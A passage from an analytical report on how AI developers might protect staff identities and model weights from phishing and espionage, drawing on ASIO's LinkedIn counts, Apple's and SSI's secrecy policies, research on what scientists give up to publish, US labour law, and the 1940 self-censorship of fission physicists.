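The experimenters in all of these studies already had their recipients, so they measured only how much personal information improves a message. They did not test the first step of a real attack, choosing whom to write to. That choice may matter more for an AI developer. In the invented example of a developer with 3,000 credited staff, an adversary who knew who worked on training could reach 25 times as many people with access, whereas personalisation roughly tripled clicks in Braunschweig. The 25-fold figure is only an illustration, and no one has measured the equivalent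 at a real company.

### Protecting people whose names are known

Even a poor phishing email often works if enough people receive it. The adapted spam in 2024 had a click rate of 12 per cent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten employees clicks is 72 per cent. At 54 per cent, a click is almost certain. Making researchers harder to find or profile can lower the risk, but a company also needs to ensure that one mistake doesn't give the attacker anything valuable.

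Email filters can stop a phishing message before anyone can click on it. SweetSpecter had the names and addresses of OpenAI employees, but its emails did not reach their corporate accounts. Language models may improve these filters. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in 20 would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing such a test. For someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day, that filter would block two or three of them daily, which is too many to be practical.

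A security key can keep an attacker out even after someone enters a password on a fake page. The key is a small device that works only with the genuine website, so the attacker gets nothing useful to pass on. Temporary codes don't give the same protection, because the Iranian hackers' page passed them on while they were still valid. The login steps that Check Point found in the hackers' software include passwords, codes and phone prompts, but not security keys.

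Protecting the computer itself is harder. The North Korean hackers infected fully updated machines, so Weidemann advised researchers to use separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, dealing with other researchers, opening strangers' files and doing their own work. This is a nuisance for AI researchers, who exchange code all the time, but it prevents a malicious file from a supposed collaborator from reaching the employer's training code.

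The most reliable protection is to limit what any one account can reach. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the Braunschweig experiment, recommends stricter containment because it assumes personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. It also recommends including personalised messages in security training, so that employees don't treat a correct detail about their work as proof that the sender is genuine. Containment protects the company's secrets more than it protects the employee, who may still lose her private correspondence.

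A researcher can also make her website harder for software to use without taking it down. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) proposes adding text to a page to mislead language models used to extract personal information from it. Human readers can still find the information, so this wouldn't stop a determined spy, but an attacker might have to go back to spending half an hour on each person.

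Unlike hiding names, these measures still work if an attacker learns a name from a former colleague or a leaked database. They also let researchers keep the credit for their papers. A company can apply them to everyone with access, including people who aren't named on any paper. The main drawback is that the company has to protect every account that could lead to something valuable, including those of new employees and outside contractors, and keep doing so as attackers change their methods.

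The company has much less control over personal accounts. SweetSpecter wrote to personal as well as corporate addresses, and the Iranian hackers used WhatsApp. Intelligence services also approach people on networking sites, where an employer's email filters don't apply. A company can give employees security keys for their personal accounts and pay for a second computer, but it can't monitor their private messages without intruding on their lives. The account provider can often do more. Google, for example, warns Gmail users when it sees that government-backed hackers have targeted them.

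Technical protection also doesn't help much if the attacker wants to meet in person. In one WhatsApp message, the Iranian hackers suggested a meeting in Tel Aviv. Check Point thought this might have been a trick to get the target to agree to an online meeting sooner, but it couldn't rule out that the hackers intended more than computer crime. An employer can ask staff to report such invitations, then check whether the sender works for the company he claims to represent. But an employee may not report an invitation that came to her own phone and seemed unrelated to work.

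## Government staff told to keep their clearances off LinkedIn

Because employers can't filter the messages their staff get on LinkedIn, several governments have tried to make their staff harder to pick out there. ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, has been doing this since at least 2021 and has published figures during that time. It mainly asks people to stop advertising their security clearance, which is permission from a government to see secret material after a background check.

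A clearance reveals a person's access more directly than any job title does. An outsider could only estimate the chance that Tamsin Orrell had access to model weights. A profile that mentions a top-secret clearance shows strangers that its owner is allowed to see secrets, though not which ones.

### ASIO's counts

Mike Burgess, ASIO's director-general, has cited several searches of professional networking sites in his speeches.

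| Year | People found | What their profiles showed | Sites searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 22,000 | Access to classified or confidential information | Unclear |
| 2023 | Nearly 16,000 | A security clearance | The best-known sites |
| 2023 | 1,000 more | Work in the intelligence community | The best-known sites |
| 2024 | 14,000 | A clearance or work in the intelligence community | One site |
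| 2025 | Nearly 2,500 | A clearance | Apparently one site |
| 2025 | 1,300 | Work in the "national security community" | Apparently one site |
| 2025 | More than 35,000 | Any sign of access to sensitive information | One site |

Burgess gave the latest figures in July 2025 in a public lecture, *Counting and Countering the Cost of Espionage*. According to Rintoul's *ASIO spy boss Mike Burgess warns espionage at ‘unprecedented levels’ as Aussies*, he said the numbers had fallen since he first raised the alarm two years earlier. The published count of declared clearances fell by about 84 per cent, from nearly 16,000 to nearly 2,500. But the first figure came from what Burgess called a quick scan of several sites, as Information Age reported at the time, and the second apparently came from one site.

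Burgess's *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* allows a fairer comparison because it also covers a single site. It mentioned 14,000 people who showed either a clearance or work in intelligence. The nearest equivalent in 2025 is the 2,500 people with a clearance plus the 1,300 in national security. That is at most 3,800 people, a drop of at least 73 per cent. Thousands of people may have taken his advice within a year and a half, but ASIO may also have searched differently.

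The largest figures suggest the opposite trend, a rise of about 60 per cent from 22,000 people in 2021 to 35,000 in 2025. However, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the 35,000 as people whose profiles indicate access to "sensitive and potentially classified information", which a profile can do without mentioning a clearance. Information Age described the 22,000 as showing off their access to confidential information, and iStart's *Spy boss* described them as announcing their access to classified information. Neither description makes clear whether ASIO counted only people who named a clearance.

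Second-hand descriptions of these figures are also unreliable. About 7,000 of the 35,000 people mentioned defence work. RNZ (2025) called them public servants, while *Lax Aussies making themselves easy spy targets* (Giannini) said they referred to the defence sector and critical technologies, a description that would include private contractors.

A small change in search terms can greatly alter a count. ASIO found about 400 people who said they worked on AUKUS, the pact with Britain and the United States under which Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. When it included broader references to "submarines" and "nuclear", it found more than 2,000.

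The figures therefore don't form a series and can't show whether Australians as a whole now reveal less. Explicit mentions of a clearance probably did become rarer after 2023, since Burgess said so in a speech meant to worry his audience. It is unclear how much an awareness campaign contributed. Information Age links one to the 2021 count but doesn't make clear which came first.

Both changes could also be real, because someone can delete the words "top-secret clearance" and keep a job title that requires it. An engineer who says she works on AUKUS tells a spy almost as much about her access as one who names her clearance, and more about what she knows.

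### The agencies' case

In his 2024 speech, Burgess described a foreign intelligence team that searched networking sites for Australians with access to privileged information. Its members used false names and posed as consultants, recruiters or academics, sometimes from an invented company called Data 31. They usually offered thousands of dollars for reports on subjects such as trade or defence, and more for inside information. One target, whom Burgess calls Ian, asked about pay, and the team offered him a free trip abroad before ASIO intervened.

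Burgess said that this method costs little and that spies can send hundreds of friend requests a day. A profile that mentions a clearance saves them the work of deciding whom to contact. In *Federal workers are advertising their security clearances on LinkedIn* (Taylor, 2022), Stuart McKenzie of the security company Mandiant says that someone who reveals recent work on a sensitive project also increases the risk to former colleagues. An employee who considers only her own career has no reason to consider that risk, so employers have a fair argument for setting a rule.

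But the rule can achieve only so much, because contacting people online takes so little effort. A team that sends 250 requests a day would need ten days to contact all 2,500 Australians who still declared a clearance. People who delete the mention of their clearance become less likely to hear from a spy, but the spy may write to someone else instead, which still helps the country if that person knows less.

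Spies also want people without clearances. In October 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published an investigation into LinkedIn accounts that the Australian police attribute to China's Ministry of State Security. The accounts approached more than 100 people linked to Australia between 2016 and 2025, according to ASPI's *Alleged Chinese spies courted Australian officials on LinkedIn* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely groundless". Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) reports that the people approached included staff of tourism and investment agencies, as well as retired police officers, whom the operators contacted in the name of Data 31.

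One account recruited Alexander Csergo, a businessman living in Shanghai, who wrote reports for cash. An Australian court later convicted him of reckless foreign interference. An order to public servants would not have applied to him. Another target, an employee of the government's trade agency, refused payment because of his job but offered to introduce the sender to people he knew.

Some spies don't need to search profiles, because their targets apply to them. In the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service said that Chinese military intelligence also advertises jobs for foreign policy and defence analysts. Applicants often have no direct access to classified information. Once they are hired, the supposed employer presses them for non-public material, which it can combine with more sensitive reporting. Applicants would have to describe their experience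 to get the job even if their public profiles were empty.

Burgess has repeatedly conceded in speeches that people need to market themselves. In 2023 he accepted that job applicants may have to mention a clearance, and objected only to mentioning it on a networking site. This is a sensible compromise for government work, because an agency can check a clearance in official records and the applicant can mention it privately. Martin reports in *Espionage costing Australia $8 billion each year, warns intelligence chief* that Burgess also said the vast majority of Australians approached in this way resist, report or ignore the approach. This suggests that awareness may protect people even if they remain easy to find.

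### Britain's campaign and its order

Britain has tried both an awareness campaign and an order. In 2021 the government agency that advised organisations on protective security launched "Think Before You Link", which warned about fake profiles. MI5, the domestic security service, said at the time that people using such profiles had approached at least 10,000 Britons over five years. The campaign taught people to recognise suspicious profiles, report them and remove them from their contacts, all of which they can do while keeping a public profile for their careers.

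The Ministry of Defence went further in the summer of 2022. According to Taylor, who relays a report by The Telegraph, the ministry told staff in an internal memo that they "must remove [their clearances] from their social networking profiles immediately". The quoted instruction doesn't require them to hide that they worked for the ministry.

Days later, Taylor still found several people advertising high-level British clearances, though they may not have worked for the ministry. She also sent connection requests to a handful of Americans who advertised a top-secret clearance, and almost all accepted. The American government had only encouraged its staff to be careful about what they posted and never to accept requests from strangers, as Taylor was. Her sample was tiny, but it suggests that people who reveal too much may also ignore other advice. If they have already connected with a spy,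 deleting the clearance from their profile would not remove that contact.

### ICWATCH and the copies of old profiles

Staff who obey such an order can't delete copies that other people have already made. In May 2015 Transparency Toolkit, a small group that made research software for journalists and activists, published ICWATCH, a searchable database of more than 27,000 public profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. The profiles belonged to people who appeared to work for American intelligence agencies or their contractors. The group had found many of them by searching for the code names of surveillance programmes, which people had listed as work experience. WikiLeaks soon took over hosting the database after its creators received threats.

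A code name on a CV reveals more than a clearance does because it shows which secrets the person may know. It can also mislead, since some code names are also ordinary words or the names of commercial products. AI developers face a similar risk if an engineer lists an internal project name. The name means nothing to most readers, but anyone who later learns what it refers to can search for everyone who listed it.

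The makers of ICWATCH wanted the public to learn about surveillance. Journalists could use the database to find out which contractors supplied staff to programmes the government would not discuss. A foreign intelligence service could run the same search to find those employees. The case for removing such details is therefore stronger when the public has another way to learn what an agency or a company is doing.

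### What AI developers could copy

AI researchers don't normally have security clearances, so the closest equivalent is a specific role, such as work on pretraining. A developer that followed the British order would let staff name their employer but ask them to leave such roles off their profiles. Some technology companies have gone further and asked staff not to name their employer at all.

An AI researcher who removes her role from LinkedIn gives up more than a submarine engineer who removes her clearance. The engineer can still describe her skills, but the researcher may have no way to describe hers without naming her role. Future employers also have no official register where they can check what she did. AI researchers change employers often, so many of them would need to prove their past work within a few years.

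A company also has less power than a government to enforce silence. Australian government workers and clearance holders must report suspicious approaches, and people who leak classified information can go to prison. An AI developer mostly relies on contracts and goodwill. It can dismiss an employee who ignores its rule, but that threat does little to deter someone who is already leaving. Reporting is easier for a company to copy, since ASIO accepts reports from any worker and the Canadian service advises people to go to their company's security office.

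If a developer matched the 84 per cent drop in the most favourable reading of ASIO's figures, 16 of every 100 people who advertise their access would still do so. They would be enough targets for a phishing campaign as small as SweetSpecter's against OpenAI.

Asking staff to omit sensitive details could still be worthwhile if the company chooses those details carefully. The name of an unreleased model, or of the system that stores its weights, would mainly help a spy. A future employer may only need to read "I work on training", so leaving out such names would do little harm to their careers, particularly if the company asks staff before they write their profiles.

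### Hiding staff or vetting them

Security experts who advise AI developers have concentrated on controlling access. The main recommendations of RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights include keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them and setting up programmes to detect insider threats, but not hiding who works at the company.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere which improvements mattered most. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states, followed by sharing threat intelligence and incident reports. Such sharing could include the names of fake recruiters, much as Burgess publicised Data 31. None of the ten priorities with the highest importance scores is about hiding staff. The paper recommends vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI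 capabilities, but that isn't in the top ten either.

The ranking reflects whom the researchers asked and who designed the study. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could increase demand for these services. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The list doesn't include hiding staff names, but that is weak evidence that hiding them would fail, because the experts may never have considered it.

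Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level of security includes a review of staff profiles, which is the closest RAND's experts come to recommending silence. The review resembles ASIO's advice to leave out the clearance but keep the name.

Vetting and access control also address threats from insiders, which hiding staff can't. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a recording device allegedly hidden in the company's executive conference room, according to a CNBC report that ASPI summarises. OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Whether or not the allegation is true, an employee can find out where colleagues meet without a contributor list.

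But vetting can treat people unfairly in ways that hiding names does not. Burgess recalled in his 2024 speech that in the 1960s the Australian government denied gay people access to highly sensitive information, and that an ASIO officer had to keep a list of gay public servants. The officer hated the job, and in the early 1970s he wrote a memo arguing that a person's sexuality didn't make them a security risk. The government eventually changed its policy.

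If the leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team is representative, an AI developer that treated nationality in the same way and denied access to people born in China would lose much of its talent. It would still have to watch for insiders among everyone else.

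## Apple and Safe Superintelligence: staff asked not to name their employer

An employee who deletes her clearance or role from a profile still shows whom she works for. At least two companies have asked AI staff not to name their employer either. Apple did so around 2015, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI) did so ten years later. Apple had more than 100,000 employees and began to relax its secrecy within about a year to hire better researchers. SSI had about 20 employees when its policy became known, and most of its secrecy was still in place in the summer of 2026.

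### Apple's AI recruits in 2015

In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that Apple's secrecy was holding back its work on AI. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015), which summarises the story, Apple didn't let new AI recruits update their LinkedIn profiles or announce their jobs on Twitter. Its researchers presented no papers at conferences and didn't say who they worked for unless someone asked.

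The claim about job announcements comes from one person, Graham Taylor, a machine learning professor at the University of Guelph in Canada. He was describing the rule from outside the company, though professors often hear such things from former students. Business Insider's *Apple's culture of secrecy is reportedly hurting its artificial intelligence efforts* repeats the claim and credits Bloomberg, so it isn't a second source.

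Apple's rule would have hidden a recruit from someone searching LinkedIn, but not from someone who met her at a conference and asked where she worked. Apple was apparently trying to protect its inventions rather than its staff. It told its AI teams to lock their offices when they left and kept them from knowing what similar teams were doing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*.

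The academics Bloomberg interviewed thought Apple's secrecy was driving good candidates away. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, said that "the really strong people" did not want to work in a closed environment. They wanted to know who their colleagues would be, how much freedom they would have and whether they could remain part of the scientific community. Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto said that Apple was "completely out of the loop".

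These are informed opinions, but nobody published figures on how many candidates turned Apple down. Business Insider noted that Apple had hired influential researchers from Microsoft, so secrecy didn't deter everyone. It also noted that Apple was advertising hundreds of AI-related jobs, but that doesn't show whether anyone suitable applied.

The effect of secrecy on Apple's products is even harder to determine. Apple introduced its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and later fell behind Google and Amazon. According to the Daily Herald's *Apple to start publishing AI research to hasten deep learning*, researchers blamed this partly on the ban on publishing, which made it harder for Apple to benefit from advances elsewhere. But Apple also limited how much customer data it sent from iPhones to its servers. Machine learning depends on large amounts of data, so this limit could have put Siri at a disadvantage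 even if Apple's engineers had been free to publish.

### Apple lets its researchers publish

In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as a director of AI research. He kept his university post. In December he told a conference in Barcelona that Apple's AI researchers could now publish. An attendee photographed his slide, which read: "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes."

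Salakhutdinov said the aim of publishing was to attract and keep talented people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). This is better evidence of a hiring problem than the professors' complaints, because Apple had no reason to invent one. The Daily Herald adds that Apple had been buying AI start-ups, including the Seattle company Turi for $200 million, to make up for the people it couldn't hire. Buying a start-up is a poor way to hide recruits, since its staff are usually known before the sale.

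Apple posted its first AI paper on 22 December. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) notes that the company had submitted the paper for review on 15 November, before Salakhutdinov's talk. The paper described a way of making computer-generated images realistic enough to train image-recognition software. One author's old department at the University of Maryland celebrated him in *Apple Publishes Artificial Intelligence Paper for the First Time Ever*, and in 2017 the paper shared the best paper award at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. A year earlier, Apple would have kept the same work internal, and its authors would have received no public credit.

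In July 2017 Apple launched the Apple Machine Learning Journal, a website about its engineers' work (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*). Several early articles explained the engineers' methods but credited only a team, such as "Siri Team".

None of these reports mentions whether Apple also dropped its rule against announcing new jobs. Salakhutdinov had announced his appointment on Twitter, but he was a director, and the rule may have covered only ordinary recruits. Apple's experience therefore shows most clearly how a ban on publishing affects hiring. The effect of the LinkedIn rule alone is unknown because Apple imposed both at once.

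### SSI and its 20 employees

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It wants to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that outperforms human experts in almost every field, and initially said it would release nothing until it had done so.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. According to Israel Hayom's account of the report, candidates invited to the office also had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Both details came from unnamed sources, the second from only one. According to another passage of the report, copied in lennxa's blog post *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, few of SSI's staff were well known because Sutskever wanted promising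 people he could mentor, rather than experienced ones who might soon leave for another employer and take what they had learned with them.

Soon afterwards, Calcalist's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* reported that SSI employees did not list the company on LinkedIn, that its Tel Aviv office had no sign and that many of its staff worked from home. It also named an academic who had joined the engineering team there, so a journalist could find at least one recruit despite the policy.

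By August 2026 SSI had grown to more than 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, agreed to invest $5 billion and give SSI access to its newest hardware, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. But in two years SSI had published no research, and its website still had little beyond a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

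None of these 2026 reports mentions LinkedIn. SSI may still discourage its staff from naming it there, but the latest evidence that staff left it off their profiles is from 2025.

SSI does not appear to have given security as the reason for the policy. In its founding statement, it promised to insulate "safety, security, and progress" from commercial pressure and to "scale in peace", but didn't mention hiding staff. The Faraday cage suggests that the company worries about leaks. Its preference for people who are unlikely to leave suggests that it also worries about losing staff to rivals, and leaving SSI off their LinkedIn profiles also makes them harder for rivals to find.

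SSI may also ask staff not to name it because it wants to hide what it is working on. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one he had worked on at OpenAI, and investors and competitors would like to know what it is. If outsiders could identify all 20 employees, they could read their theses and old papers. If seven of the 20 had written about the same obscure training method, outsiders would have a good idea of SSI's plans without deceiving anybody. A staff list would reveal much less about a company with thousands of employees, who between them have worked on nearly everything.

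### Why silence suits a small company better

Hiding affiliation also conceals more about who can access the model weights when the company is small. Only 5 per cent of the 2,000 staff at Tamsin Orrell's invented employer had access, but in a company of 20, most people may need it. A small company is also more likely to succeed in hiding all its staff.

For illustration, suppose that each employee independently keeps quiet with a probability of 98 per cent:

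| | 20 employees | 50 employees | 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| Chance that an identified employee has access | 75% | 70% | 5% |
| Employees who reveal their employer, on average | 0.4 | 1 | 40 |
| Chance that at least one person with access does so | 26% | 51% | 87% |

In this example, the smallest company will probably keep everyone who has access hidden, while the largest will almost certainly fail to, even though its staff are just as careful. Growing from 20 to 50 people, roughly as SSI did, nearly doubles the chance that somebody with access becomes visible.

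A company without a product also has fewer employees who need to say where they work. Salespeople, support staff and recruiters can't hide whom they represent. SSI had nothing to sell, but in early August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that it planned to release its first model that month. No launch had become public by early October. If SSI does start selling a model, it will have to exempt some staff from any rule against naming the company or hire outsiders to deal with customers.

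Valuable shares can make it easier for staff to accept not naming their employer. Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and about $30 billion a few months later. An employee given 0.1 per cent of the company at the lower valuation would have seen the stake rise from $5 million to almost $30 million on paper. SSI hasn't disclosed what its staff own, and they may not be able to sell it. If the company fails, they could end up with worthless shares and no public record of their work there.

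Sutskever's reputation also helps, because a recommendation from him would probably impress a future employer more than a line on LinkedIn. He can write one for each of 50 employees, but the head of a company with 5,000 can't know most of their work. An engineer there usually depends on her manager, whom other employers may not have heard of.

Still, SSI recruits little-known people, which makes its policy harder on them. They are easier to hide because nobody notices when they disappear, but they also arrive with less of a record. Two years of unseen work would hardly affect Sutskever's career, but would leave someone who joined straight from university with no public work from her career so far.

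### What scientists give up to publish

In 2016 Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, told Business Insider that if you forbid your researchers to tell people what they are doing, "you basically ruin their career". LeCun was competing with Apple for the same people and required his own researchers to publish, so he had an interest in making secrecy sound ruinous. A better measure of the harm to researchers is how much pay scientists will give up for permission to publish.

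Stern, an economist, estimated this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) from the job offers of biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts. Many had received several offers before accepting one, so he could compare what different employers had offered the same person. Comparing the salaries of people who publish with those of people who don't would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

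Suppose one biologist can earn $75,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $100,000 at one that doesn't, and she takes the higher salary. A more sought-after biologist can earn $120,000 at a firm that lets him publish or $160,000 at one that doesn't, and he chooses to publish. Someone who looked only at their salaries would see the publishing scientist earning 20 per cent more, even though both were offered 25 per cent less for the job that allowed publishing.

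In a 1999 version of the study, Stern also estimated that firms that let scientists publish paid them about 25 per cent less on average. The abstract of the 2004 journal version, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, reports a negative relationship between pay and scientific freedom but gives no percentage. In both versions, the result appears only when Stern compares job offers made to the same person, and it holds when he leaves out university jobs.

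If engineers accept 25 per cent less pay to work where they can publish, an employer that forbids publishing has to pay a third more than one that allows it. For example, an engineer who would accept $300,000 at a company where she can publish would want $400,000 at one where she can't.

That premium can easily exceed what the company gains. Hiding names saved the developer $25,000 a year per researcher in the earlier example of rival offers. A premium of one third on their $1 million salaries would be about $333,000 each. If the researchers demanded even a tenth of that, about $33,000, to stay anonymous, the developer would lose money on the rule unless it also prevented a costly theft.

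Stern's figure can only be a rough guide to AI, because he studied biologists at the end of the 1990s and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI researchers. AI researchers might want less extra pay in return for silence, since AI companies also offer computing power that universities can't match, or more, since they change jobs so often. The amount also varies from person to person. Someone who never liked writing papers would happily take the extra money, and such people are the most likely to choose a secretive employer.

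Permission to publish is also different from permission to name one's employer, and having one partly makes up for lacking the other. An engineer who has published nothing can still write that she spent three years at OpenAI, and recruiters will understand that she passed a demanding selection. A researcher who may not name her employer can still point to her papers, if the company lets her sign them. Staff lose far more when an employer forbids both, as Apple reportedly did in 2015.

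### Who loses most

Keeping an employer secret is hardest on junior researchers. Salakhutdinov could have kept quiet about Apple for years and remained a well-known professor, but a new graduate's reputation depends on what she does next. She also has less power to negotiate an exception when she is hired.

Immigrants may need to prove their achievements to the government as well as to employers. For the American O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability, a scientist without a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria. These include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, press coverage of her work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. An employer that hides its staff makes the first three harder to meet. It can still confirm her role and salary in a letter, which the immigration service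 doesn't publish. But this makes her dependent on the company, which is awkward if she wants a green card so that she can leave it. The more common H-1B visa doesn't require such proof, so secrecy may cause an H-1B holder no trouble until she tries to move to a better status.

This becomes urgent after a layoff, because an H-1B or O-1 worker then generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Spending three weeks persuading a former manager to confirm her work would use about a third of that time. If her employer was a start-up that failed, there may be no managers left to ask.

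People who leave on good terms and with funding have an easier time. In February 2026 Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* reported that a senior software engineer had left SSI to help found Attestable, a start-up that had already raised nearly $20 million. The newspaper named his old job despite SSI's policy, and that job probably impresses investors. Gross had left SSI for Meta the year before, and his role was already public because he had been chief executive.

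### Making up for lost credit

A company can replace much of the lost credit if it plans before anyone leaves. The easiest measure is a signed letter that states an employee's dates of employment, role and main contributions without disclosing secrets. She should receive a new one every year and keep it herself, with written permission to show it to prospective employers, immigration officials and courts. A promise to answer questions later is less reliable, because the company might go bankrupt or fall out with her. An outside law firm could hold a copy and confirm that it is genuine.

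A letter reaches only people a researcher has already contacted, so it won't bring her invitations or unexpected job offers, but delayed credit can. The company could publish contributors' names when it retires a model, or let each person name her employer and role from the day she leaves. The second option is better for somebody who has been laid off. By then she has lost her access but still knows the company's methods, so the company should warn her that spies may be interested in her.

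Researchers can also keep a second public identity. Salakhutdinov had his university post, and a company could let less famous staff teach one course a year or publish on a subject unrelated to their secret work. This would keep them in touch with colleagues elsewhere, which mattered a great deal to the academics who criticised Apple. Outsiders could learn less from such papers than from papers about the company's models, though a curious reader may wonder about an author's unexplained day job.

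Higher pay is the simplest compensation, and the fairest for people who don't care about recognition. Juniors and visa holders also need something else, since a larger salary can't replace scholarly articles. The company could promise them longer severance pay. If silence is likely to make a job search three months longer, three more months' salary would cover the lost income. Keeping visa holders formally employed during those months would help them more than a lump sum, because the 60-day grace period generally starts when employment ends.

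### Whether an employer may forbid it

No US federal statute deals specifically with employees who name their employer. The closest is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They may also take such complaints to the public. An engineer can hardly do this without naming her employer, so a complete ban on naming it would probably interfere with her rights. The act doesn't cover supervisors and managers, so many researchers who lead a team can't rely on it.

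The National Labor Relations Board enforces the act. In a 2023 case about Stericycle, a medical waste company, it decided that a work rule is presumed unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as restricting these rights. The employer can then defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not protect.

Protecting staff and secrets from foreign spies would very likely count as such an interest. The employer would have more trouble with the other half of the test, because narrower rules are easy to think of. It could ask for silence only from people with access to the weights, or ask staff to hide their roles but not their employer. It could also state that employees remain free to discuss pay and working conditions with anyone.

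Whether an employer can legally tell staff not to name it may depend on when somebody complains. The National Labor Relations Board adopted one test for workplace rules in 2004 and another in 2017, and its majority tends to change with the presidency. In 2018 its general counsel said the legality of rules about using an employer's name depends on the individual case, but a successor withdrew that guidance in 2021.

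Quicken Loans, a mortgage lender, forbade its mortgage bankers to disclose personnel information, including colleagues' contact details. The National Labor Relations Board found the rule unlawful, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. But employees need their colleagues' contact details to organise, and it is less obvious that they need to name their employer on LinkedIn.

California, where both Apple and SSI have offices, gives employees additional protection. Its Labor Code bars employers from requiring silence about working conditions, though employees still may not disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. The code doesn't define working conditions, so a court would have to decide whether it protects a profile that gives only the company's name. A post about long hours at a named company is clearly closer to what the law protects.

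A company could argue that the profile discloses proprietary information. That argument might work for a complete staff list that the company had guarded carefully, but it is weak for one person's own job, which her family, her bank and probably her landlord know about.

California law also voids most contracts that keep people from practising their profession. In 2020 a state appeals court refused to enforce an investment firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field. A researcher forbidden to say where she had worked for the past three years would struggle to get hired, so she could make a similar argument. That argument is much weaker while she still has the job, so a rule that ends when she leaves is safer for the company and better for her.

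Other California laws protect particular kinds of speech. Employers may not control their staff's political activities, and this rule could protect an engineer who adds her employer's name to an open letter to the government. Since January 2026 the state has also protected certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or inside the company, but that law doesn't give them a general right to tell the public where they work.

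SSI reportedly discouraged its staff from naming it as their employer but did not forbid it. A request without a penalty is easier to defend than a ban, but someone who works with the founder and 20 colleagues may not feel free to ignore it. No court seems to have ruled on a policy like this, and employees in Tel Aviv would mostly have to rely on Israeli law.

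## Whether hidden researchers can be found again

Even where an employer can legally ask staff not to name it, the request affects only what they publish afterwards. Their earlier papers stay online, and people in the field may notice when new ones stop appearing. American physicists faced this problem after they began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Two experiments from early 2026 show how well language models can now identify people who write anonymously.

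### Physicists agree to stop publishing

In December 1938 scientists found that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes his plan, in which authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them.

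Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority. British physicists offered their support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, because they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. This one team defeated the plan in April 1939 by publishing an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

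Szilard tried again in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. He held back his paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded Herbert Anderson to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. In June the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who would decide what could appear. (Weart dates Breit's initiative to around the beginning of June, but Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, that Breit proposed censorship in April.) The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American journals printed about fission,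 without any government involvement.

### What Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) was a Soviet physicist who helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, and Flyorov trained as an air force engineer. He thought his country should resume nuclear research but couldn't convince his colleagues. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

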